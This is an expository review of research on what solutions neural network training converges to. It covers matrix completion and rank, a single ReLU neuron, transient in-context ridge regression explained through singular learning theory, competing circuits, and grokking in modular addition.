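The effective rank is a continuous version of rank that is close to 1 when one singular value is far larger than the rest. Minimising the nuclear norm gives x = 0, and minimising any other norm also keeps x within a finite range. But lowering the effective rank pushes x towards infinity, and no finite x makes the matrix exactly rank one.

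Razin and Cohen prove that training can take the second course. The determinant of a 2 by 2 matrix is the product of its diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, so every exact solution here has determinant −1. But under certain conditions, the determinant never changes sign during training. If it starts positive, the matrix can approach the known entries but never match them exactly.

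Suppose training has brought the three known entries to within 0.01 of their targets. The product of the off-diagonal entries is then at least 0.98, and the lower-right entry is at most 0.01 in absolute value. For the determinant to be positive, the upper-left entry must exceed 98 in absolute value. At a tolerance of 0.001, it must exceed 998. As the loss approaches zero, this entry and every norm of the matrix go to infinity, while the effective rank approaches 1.

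The result requires several conditions:

- The steps of gradient descent are infinitesimally small.
- The network has at least two layers, and they are wide enough not to limit the rank.
- The starting weights are balanced between layers, which is approximately true of small random weights.
- The starting determinant is positive, which has a probability of one half under common random initialisations.
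- The loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does for two layers when the product starts as a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, and they observe it in experiments with other starts.

The sign of the determinant depends on the random seed, and making the initial weights smaller doesn't change it. Smaller weights therefore can't make the norm rule hold when the determinant is positive. When it is negative, the theorem doesn't apply.

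The example also works when the lower-right entry isn't exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.01, and the completed matrix has rank exactly one at x = 100. If training fits the data and keeps the determinant positive, x must end at 100 or more.

### When training finds the lowest rank

Networks don't always minimise rank either. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, found that which completion a network learns depends on which entries are known. They call the known entries connected if we can get from any one to any other by moving between known entries in the same row or column. In their experiments with small random starting weights, networks consistently learned a lowest-rank completion when the entries were connected. When they weren't, the networks generally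 minimised neither rank nor nuclear norm, unless each connected group filled a complete block, in which case they minimised the nuclear norm.

One of the matrices has rows (1, ?, 3), (?, 5, ?) and (3, ?, 9). The 5 shares no row or column with the other known entries, so the weights that produce it train independently of the rest. The network first learns the four corners, which need only rank one, and then the 5. Rank-one completions of the whole matrix exist, but nothing in the loss aligns the two groups of weights, so the network learns a rank-two matrix.

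The nuclear norm rule holds for this matrix, but it doesn't determine a single completion. Many completions, including some of rank one, have the smallest possible nuclear norm, 15. Bai and colleagues found that the learned matrix didn't approach any particular completion as they made the starting weights smaller, so the random start still affects the missing entries.

Bai and colleagues prove conditions under which training minimises the nuclear norm. Their guarantee that training reaches the lowest rank is weaker, because it requires a condition on the course of training. A network that adds rank only when necessary often ends with the lowest possible rank, but each stage follows the current gradient, without any comparison of finished matrices.

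### A single ReLU neuron

All these networks compute linear functions. Vardi and Shamir proved that no useful R exists for a single neuron that computes ReLU(w·x) and is trained on squared loss. If training from zero weights ends at the fitting solution with the lowest R(w) whenever it reaches zero loss, then R must have the same value for every non-zero w, so it can't favour any solution over another.

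Their proof uses three training examples with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. The third weight, s, can be anything up to 1, because the neuron then outputs zero on the third input, as required. For any positive γ, exactly the same solutions fit, but training ends at different ones:

| γ | Final value of s |
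|---|---|
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The difference arises early in training. The second weight rises at first, so the neuron gives a positive output on the third input, and the gradient pushes s down to correct this. Later the second weight falls towards −1 and the output on that input becomes zero, so the example stops contributing to the gradient and s stops changing. A larger γ pushes s further before this happens.

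Each of these endpoints fits all of these datasets, so R must have the same value at every endpoint. Rotating the inputs rotates the training trajectory, and scaling the targets scales it. Vardi and Shamir therefore repeat the argument for every rotation and scale, which shows that R is the same at all non-zero points.

They also prove that an approximate rule still holds. If w* is the fitting solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, training from zero ends at a solution whose norm is at most 2|w*|, because the distance from the current weights to any fitting solution never increases during training. The distance to w* starts at |w*|, so the endpoint is within |w*| of w* and therefore within 2|w*| of zero. If |w*| is small, this bound is enough for standard guarantees of generalisation. In the example with γ = 5, the endpoint's norm is less than 0.1% above the minimum.

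Multiplying the neuron's output by a trained weight v changes little. Gradient descent from near zero keeps the size of v roughly equal to |w|, and an R could express this balance. Vardi and Shamir show that R could express only this balance, assuming a pattern they found in simulations but didn't prove. Balance alone doesn't imply small norms or sparsity, so it can't explain generalisation.

### Random sampling of matrices

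A prior measured on random networks is another candidate for a closed form. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) tested the volume hypothesis on networks that are products of matrices. These networks learn a low-rank matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. Here guess-and-check accepts a random network if the product of its matrices fits these sums closely enough.

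Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it is no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. The product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent normal variables, so fitting the measured sums gives no information about the unmeasured ones. At width k, the chance of generalising well differs from that of a single random draw by order 1/√k. The result covers linear networks and some nonlinear ones, such as those with tanh units. An earlier theorem guarantees that, in two-layer linear networks of any width, gradient descent from small weights generalises well with a probability that rises with width. Alexander and colleagues describe this as the first proven case in which guess-and-check does worse than gradient descent.

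Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, most random products that fit the data are close to it. For linear networks of depth d whose product is rescaled to a fixed size, the probability of failure is of order 1/d.

In experiments, the true matrix was 5 by 5 with rank one, and the networks were fitted to 15 measurements. Over eight trials per setting, guess-and-check did worse as the networks got wider and better as they got deeper, up to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with a variant of ReLU that the theory doesn't cover.

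The width theorem keeps the required training loss fixed as the width grows, so it leaves open whether guess-and-check would generalise at each width if the required loss were low enough. The depth theorem assumes the rescaling and the width theorem doesn't, so they describe different priors. Even so, random products lose their bias towards low rank as the width grows, while gradient descent still finds low-rank matrices, and a prior based on random weights can't explain this difference.

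### Which formulas remain possible

Razin and Cohen's result shows that minimizing a norm can't be the general rule for matrix completion, but minimizing rank or something like it still could be. Vardi and Shamir's theorem is broader in that it excludes every exact rule that depends only on the final weights, but it applies to squared loss. For classification, they cite work that extends maximum-margin results to some nonlinear networks.

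Their three-example dataset is also a problem for Bayesian accounts in which the likelihood depends only on whether a solution fits. The same solutions fit when γ is 1, 2 or 5, so any such account gives the same posterior in all three cases, whatever its prior. But training gives a different answer in each case. The differences are small here, however, and a theory that predicts the solution to within a fraction of a percent would be good enough for most purposes.

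A formula could also depend on more than the finished solution. Woodworth and colleagues' formula contains the starting scale, and a formula for Razin and Cohen's matrix could contain the sign of the starting determinant. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for an R that depends on the training data, but they say the dependence must be simple. Otherwise, we could set R to 0 for whichever solution training finds on a given dataset and to 1 for all others. That formula would always be right, but we would have to run training to evaluate it.

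## In-context regression, where a general solution comes and goes

The formulas in the last section predict where training ends. A closed-form account that also includes the amount of data, as Marty and colleagues' compression score did, predicts a sequence of solutions. Researchers have tested this idea most closely on a regression task in which small transformers learn a general method and later lose it.

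Transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, use attention heads to read a sequence. They can learn in context, which means picking up a pattern from examples in their input and applying it to a new case without changing their parameters.

### Two ways to predict the next output

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. Each input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its output is

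y = t · x + noise

where t is a list of eight coefficients, which we can call a rule, and the noise has a variance σ² of 0.125. Before training, the researchers drew M rules at random from a normal distribution. Each training sequence uses one of these rules throughout. At every position, the network has to predict the next output from the new input and the pairs before it.

One way to do this is to memorise all M rules. The memorising predictor gives each rule a weight proportional to

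exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the sum of the rule's squared errors on the pairs seen so far. It then predicts with the weighted average of the M rules. The general predictor is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients directly to the pairs in the sequence, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero while there are few pairs. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the M training rules. Ridge regression has the lowest possible loss on new rules from the same normal distribution.

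For example, suppose there is one coefficient, the training rules have slopes 1 and 3, and the first pair is x = 1 and y = 1.8. The memorising predictor gives the two rules weights of 0.96 and 0.04, so it estimates a slope of 1.08. Ridge regression estimates 1.8 / 1.125 = 1.6. If the sequence comes from one of the training rules, 1.08 is the better estimate. If it comes from a new rule with slope 1.8, ridge regression will approach 1.8 as more pairs arrive, while the memorising predictor will settle on 1. Testing a network on new rules therefore shows which method it is closer to.

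As M grows, the training rules cover the possibilities more densely and the two predictors become more alike. But for any finite M, the memorising predictor still has a slightly lower loss on the training sequences.

### Transient ridge regression

Allan Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that fully trained transformers behave like the memorising predictor when M is small and like ridge regression when M is large. Madhur Panwar and colleagues then noticed that, for some intermediate values of M, the error on new rules falls during training and later rises again. Carroll and colleagues call this transient ridge, and studied it in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 (2^15) and trained each network from the same initial parameters for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step.

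| Number of rules, M | Step with the lowest error on new rules | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | Memorising |
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge regression |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

With 16 to 128 rules, the networks approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorising predictor. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

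The detour also shows up on familiar data. Carroll and colleagues recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences, generated from a rule that every training set contained. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each training run as a path. With few rules in the training set, the path led straight to the memorising predictor. With more rules, it bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. Carroll and colleagues warn that random drift can produce similar bends, but they trust these because the turning points coincide with the lowest error on new rules.

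A preference for simplicity could explain why the networks learn ridge regression even though the memorising predictor has a lower loss. That lower loss could explain why they later move away from ridge regression. To explain both, we need a trade-off between simplicity and loss that shifts during training.

### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory derives such a trade-off for Bayesian learning. Classical statistics assumes that any small change to the best parameters changes the model's predictions. Watanabe's theory covers models that break this assumption, such as neural networks, whose parameters can often change in many directions without affecting the output.

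Consider a small region of parameter space around a solution u. After n examples, the region's posterior probability is proportional to the average of e^(−nL(w)) over the region, weighted by the prior. Here L is the average loss per example, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. A setting w contributes much to this average only if its loss is within about 1/n of L(u). The average is therefore roughly

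e^(−nL(u)) × (volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of L(u))

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast this volume shrinks. If we allow an excess loss of ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. Setting ε to 1/n gives n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm of the whole expression gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly with n, including the effect of the prior.

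If a model has a single parameter w and the excess loss is w², the values that keep the excess loss within ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the allowed range shrinks only as ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and flat directions reduce this number. We can therefore think of λ as half the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses.

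Now compare two solutions. The simple one has a higher loss, by ΔL, and the complex one has a higher coefficient, by Δλ. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write the point at which the posterior switches between them as

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

In an invented example with ΔL = 0.05 and Δλ = 450, the right-hand side is 9,000, so the switch comes at about n = 104,000.

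| Examples, n | Complex solution's advantage, nΔL | Simple solution's advantage, Δλ log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 4,145 | e^3,645 to 1 for the simple one |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,181 | e^181 to 1 for the simple one |
| 104,000 | 5,200 | 5,198 | Roughly even |
| 110,000 | 5,500 | 5,224 | e^276 to 1 for the complex one |

Both advantages change smoothly, but the posterior moves almost entirely from one solution to the other within a few thousand examples.

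Carroll and colleagues apply this to the number of rules, M. When M is small, memorising should have both a lower loss and a lower coefficient than ridge regression, so networks should memorise straight away. As M grows, the coefficient for memorising should rise above that of ridge regression while the loss gap shrinks, so networks should learn ridge regression first and keep it for longer. In the invented example, halving ΔL and doubling Δλ moves the switch to memorising from 104,000 to about 470,000. When M is very large, the switch should come too late to see.

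This account predicts stages without path dependence. A Bayesian posterior depends on which examples the learner has seen, but not on their order. Each stage follows from n, the losses and the coefficients, so we can predict the memorising stage without knowing that ridge regression came before it.

### The measured coefficients

To estimate λ, Carroll and colleagues started from a trained network and let its parameters wander nearby, using gradient steps with added noise. They then measured how much the loss rose on average. A solution with many flat directions gives a small rise and a low estimate. (Other researchers have used the coefficient to study delayed generalisation and language models.)

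The results mostly matched the explanation. The loss gap between the two predictors shrank as M grew. Among networks that ended up memorising, the estimated coefficient rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where transient ridge begins. This crossing is the study's best evidence, because the estimation method does not force it to occur there. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

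But the coefficient for memorising stopped rising once M passed 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suggest that the networks may have only partly learned the memorising predictor. At high M, no network memorises, so there is no memorising solution to measure. The claim that a memorising solution would be far more complex than ridge regression is therefore untested in the cases where ridge regression lasted.

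The theory also predicts that, for any finite M, a network should eventually leave ridge regression, because the nL term comes to dominate. The networks trained with 362 or more rules did not leave it. They may have been too small to store so many rules accurately, or training may have been too short. Training may also have made the networks less able to change, as many internal weights in similar networks collapse towards zero late in training. Another possibility is that gradient descent does not follow the Bayesian trade-off at this point. Smaller networks stopped memorising at slightly lower values of M, so capacity probably has some effect, but Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

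### Fitting the trade-off to training runs

Carroll and colleagues predicted only the direction of each effect. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to predict transformers' outputs in numbers. They trained networks on three kinds of problem, each with D training tasks, where D plays the role of M:

- In balls and urns, each urn contains a different mix of balls, and the network predicts the next ball drawn from one urn. The memorising predictor works out which of the D urns is in use. The general predictor counts the balls drawn so far.
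- Linear regression is much the same as in Carroll and colleagues' study.
- In classification, the network sees noisy items with labels and then a noisy copy of one of the items. The memorising predictor uses the labels of the D training items, and the general predictor uses the labels in the sequence.

Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer's output as a mixture, with weight p on the memorising predictor and 1 − p on the general one. They treat p as a posterior probability:

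log [p / (1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general predictors. To estimate them, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a computer program, compressed the program together with any data it needed, and counted the bits. Finding ΔL, K_M and K_G doesn't require training a network.

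The three remaining parameters are fitted to the networks' behaviour. The first, γ, sets how quickly evidence builds up. The second, α, allows for diminishing returns, so that with α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence. The third, β, adjusts the penalty for complexity, so that with β = 0.5, a predictor that takes 100 times as many bits has only 10 times the penalty.

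Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on 72 combinations of problem, sequence length, number of dimensions and network width, each with 11 training runs at different values of D. They fitted the model's parameters on 80% of the pairs of N and D and held out the other 20%. Averaged over the combinations, the model explained 97% of the variance in the networks' regression outputs. It had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their outputs on balls and urns, and an agreement score of 0.92 on classification. They also report an almost perfect match on the held-out pairs. But these pairs came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them is easier than predicting a new problem or a much longer run.

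The model also predicts how long the general solution lasts. The two predictors have equal weight when

N = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2 / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks increases the complexity gap and reduces ΔL, and the exponent magnifies both effects. If the complexity term doubles, ΔL halves and α is 0.5, the wait becomes 16 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on balls and urns, training for up to 10 million steps for 512 urns. The wait did grow more than proportionally with D, but the last two networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the model predicted.

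In regression with 256 or 512 rules, the networks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorising one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as evidence against a permanent threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues described. They think networks trained on many rules would also memorise if trained for long enough. This would fit the Bayesian account better than Carroll and colleagues' results seemed to.

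Wider networks memorised more, which the model captures with a smaller β. The fitted β fell exponentially as the feedforward layers got wider, so larger networks may penalise complexity less. But the model doesn't explain why width should change β.

### Whether training resembles Bayesian updating

In the free-energy formula, n is the number of examples that a Bayesian learner has taken into account. Nobody has proved that t steps of gradient descent correspond to any particular n. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between t and n an open problem.

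*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers in this field answer the objection. They treat Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training, use it to make predictions about stages, and test those predictions on networks trained in the usual way. The model can then be useful even if it matches real training only approximately.

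Elliott and colleagues ran such a test in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. They replaced the loss in the free-energy formula with regret, the gap between the reward a network gets and the best possible reward. Their network controlled a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid, with the cheese in the top-left corner more often than elsewhere. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to wherever the cheese was. The estimated coefficient rose sharply each time the regret dropped, as the theory predicts. But during the last stage, the coefficient slowly fell in every run while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

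The general pattern of falling loss and rising complexity is only weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because step-by-step theories predict it too. Zhang and colleagues' networks, for example, used more units after each drop in loss.

Wurgaft and colleagues deal with the mismatch between steps and examples by fitting α and γ to the networks. This works well over most of training, but there are signs that the networks weren't tracking a posterior. With a constant learning rate, some stopped partway between the general and memorising predictors, whereas the posterior should move all the way to memorising. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this. In one regression setting, it worked after a learning-rate warm-up of 500 steps but not after one of 5,000. The Bayesian model has no learning rate, so it can't predict this difference.

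A separate worry is that a formula with enough fitted parameters can match almost anything. This one has three, which is few for a whole grid of training runs, and the fit got worse when Wurgaft and colleagues removed any one of them. But in three of the classification settings, the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size when D was small, yet the transformers clearly favoured memorising, so Wurgaft and colleagues also had to manually multiply the size of the general predictor's program by five. Copying a label from the context seems to be harder for a transformer than the length of a program suggests.

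Joar Skalse's more basic criticism of singular learning theory is that it leaves out the facts that determine a network's inductive bias. A function's local learning coefficient depends on how a particular architecture represents the function, and Skalse points out that a learning machine could satisfy all the theory's assumptions and still generalise badly. For example, a model might leave a thousand parameters free when it implements a lookup table, but require an exact value for every parameter when it implements a simple rule. The lookup table would then have the lower coefficient, and the free-energy formula would correctly predict that a Bayesian learner starts with the table. To explain why real networks generalise, we also need to know why their architectures give low coefficients to the kinds of function that work well on real problems. Skalse expects the answer to involve computational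 complexity.

Carroll and colleagues can reply that their explanation doesn't need a general theory of which functions get low coefficients, because they measured the coefficient in the architecture they were studying. But they could measure it only after training the networks, so Skalse's criticism seems right about prediction, even if the free-energy formula describes the trade-off correctly. Wurgaft and colleagues can calculate complexity in advance, but their measure ignores the architecture, which is probably why it needed the factor of five.

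### Faster circuits

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy explain transience by how fast the competing circuits form. In their simplified model of classification, the general circuit forms first because it learns faster, and it doesn't have to be simpler. A penalty on that circuit can then cause the network to rely on memorised labels instead.

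Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested this kind of explanation by changing the speeds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can memorise the K chains and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can use a general circuit that finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and counts what came next.

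With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went from counting symbols to memorising. With more chains, they learned the general circuit first. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with 94 chains, differing only in their seeds. Some formed the general circuit quickly, while others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues explain this split as a race between the two circuits. The network combines their predictions and gives more weight to whichever circuit is more accurate at the time. The circuit with more weight also receives a larger gradient, so it improves faster while the other stalls. As in the earlier example of rules A and B, a small early lead can decide which circuit forms, even if the other would have been better in the end.

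In one experiment, the researchers reduced the gradient for the attention to the previous symbol, which the general circuit needs. This slowed the circuit's growth without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold of 94 chains roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the current chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

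The gradient experiment is hard to reconcile with a closed-form account of the stages. It changed neither the data nor the loss or complexity of any possible solution, yet the network skipped the general stage at values of K where that stage would otherwise have appeared. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could fit the new result with different parameters, but those parameters would have to depend on how fast particular circuits learn.

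The experiment probably changed only how the networks reached their final solution. Gibson and colleagues estimate that networks trained on up to about 7,000 chains eventually memorise them, and even the tenfold threshold is well below 7,000. So a closed-form account could still be right about the final solution.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. The time the networks spent in the general stage grew roughly as 1 / (7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so a network with 6,000 chains would take about 36 times as long to start memorising as one with 1,000. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the network can't reliably store and recognise more than 7,000 chains. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the network eventually starts memorising as long as memorising has any advantage in loss. The two accounts differ on what would happen in very long runs with many tasks,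 so deciding between them would require such runs.

### Shared circuits

A general solution can also appear because it shares parts with the solution that replaces it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters, then another character from one of the same two classes. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the matching label from the sequence or memorize the labels of all 12,800 classes.

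The networks first learned to copy the matching label, and then lost this ability. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the networks recalled which label belonged to the character but could use that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence.

Both strategies used the same second layer, which finds a label in the sequence and copies it to the output. What changed was the first layer, where attention heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the second layer of checkpoints from throughout training with the second layer from the end of training. Except for those from the earliest part of training, the checkpoints behaved almost exactly as they had before the replacement.

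Singh and colleagues then trained networks on data whose labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only the general strategy could work. The networks learned it much more slowly than on the original data, where both strategies worked. When the networks were given the finished second layer from an ordinary run, the general strategy formed quickly. These results are hard to explain if the two solutions are separate candidates, because removing a competitor should then help the general solution, or at least not delay it. Here, learning the competing solution helped build a part of the network that both solutions needed.

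Singh and colleagues also varied the order of training. They first trained networks on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched them to the original data. Networks switched early went through the general stage before returning to the hybrid strategy, while those switched late never showed the general stage. Both groups ended with the hybrid strategy, so an early intervention again changed the stages but not the result.

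Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model, in which two mechanisms share some components and each has one of its own. The general mechanism learns faster because its own component is smaller, but it can't bring the loss to zero. The remaining error lets the slower mechanism keep growing, and a penalty for having both at once eventually makes the general mechanism disappear. The general mechanism remains if it can reach zero loss.

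This suggested a way to make the general strategy last. In the original data, the character to be labelled and its match in the sequence were different drawings, which made the match harder to find. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, the general strategy persisted, and it also did so in a 12-layer transformer. The free-energy formula also predicts this if the general strategy is the simpler one, because more data no longer favours the complex solution once the two solutions have the same loss.

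## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

In the in-context tasks, transformers often learned a general solution first and a memorised one later. Small networks trained on modular addition instead memorise their training examples early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then generalise almost perfectly. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported this behaviour, called it grokking.

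Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is usually prime, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Each number has its own input unit (a one-hot encoding), so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

### The circuit in the trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network solves this task. They used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon classified every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

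The trained network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. The network then computes its answer in four steps:

1. The input layer converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these together to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle. For example, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).
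4. It adds these scores over several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of p. Adding p to a sum leads back to the same point on the circle, so the circuit needs no separate step to find the remainder.

We can check this by hand for p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, where the right answer is 2:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum of k = 1 and 2 | Sum of all three |
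|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but adding frequencies increases its lead over the runner-up, from 0.38 with k = 1 alone to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.5 with three. With p = 113 and only k = 1, the lead would be about 0.0015, so the network would need very large weights to give the right answer a high probability.

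Frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine, so there are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This drop in loss is good evidence that the description is nearly complete, because the parts it leaves out were making the network slightly worse.

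### Three stages of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints using two measurements. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the network's scores, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised its examples depends little on those frequencies, so a rising excluded loss means that it increasingly relies on the general circuit, even for examples it had already memorised.

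| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Total squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high | Falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | Falls sharply |

The general circuit therefore forms gradually over thousands of epochs, while the training and test losses change little. The sudden improvement comes during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised solution, whose wrong answers on new pairs had outweighed the general circuit's correct ones.

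*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three stages, partly overlapping, in networks that learned to combine the elements of other mathematical groups. Researchers usually derive measures of a circuit's formation from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks. Someone can therefore use these measures to detect a forming circuit only if they already know what it will be. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the switch will happen.

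Later work complicates the division into stages. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on 75% of the pairs for p = 23. Many frequencies were already growing inside each neuron during memorisation, so the memorised solution was a disturbed version of the general one, not a separate lookup table. The networks first memorised pairs that appeared in the training set in both orders, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3). Their accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before they learned those too.

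He and colleagues divide generalisation into two stages. In the first, the weights kept growing while weight decay reduced the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. In the second, weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the weights were already shrinking before the test loss fell. The general pattern seems robust, but how the weights change at each stage depends on the set-up.

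### Why the general circuit replaces the memorised one

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the final outcome to a difference in efficiency between the two circuits. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller ℓ2 norm of its weights. After a network gets every training example right, larger scores still lower the loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

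Efficiency alone doesn't delay generalisation. Varma and colleagues built a simple model with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised, and trained only the strength of each. The model showed grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the general table less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, the model generalised immediately.

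The theory also predicts that weight decay favours memorising on small training sets and the general circuit on large ones. A general circuit already handles new examples, so the squared norm it needs stays the same as the training set grows, while a memorising circuit needs more because it has to store each example. Suppose that, to reach a certain score, the general circuit needs a squared norm of 800 and the memorising circuit needs 0.5 per training example. The two norms are equal at 1,600 examples, the critical size above which the general circuit has the smaller penalty. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size doesn't change.

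Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all the pairs until they learned the general circuit, then continuing on a small subset. Below a critical subset size, the networks went back to memorising and their test accuracy fell almost to zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The change was sharp and happened at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also trained 200 networks on slightly more data than the estimated critical size. At least six ended with intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83%, which suggests that the two circuits were about equally efficient in those networks.

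Ungrokking is strong evidence against path dependence in the choice between memorising and generalising. These networks started the second phase with a complete general circuit and still lost it. Weight decay keeps changing the weights after the error reaches zero, unlike in the example of rules A and B, so the solution a network learns first need not last.

But Varma and colleagues' theory depends on weight decay, and other researchers have observed grokking without it, though Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker. This is plausible, because Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent slowly drifts towards large margins in linear classifiers. The theory also assumes that there are no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency, which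 is less likely to be true for a task such as predicting text.

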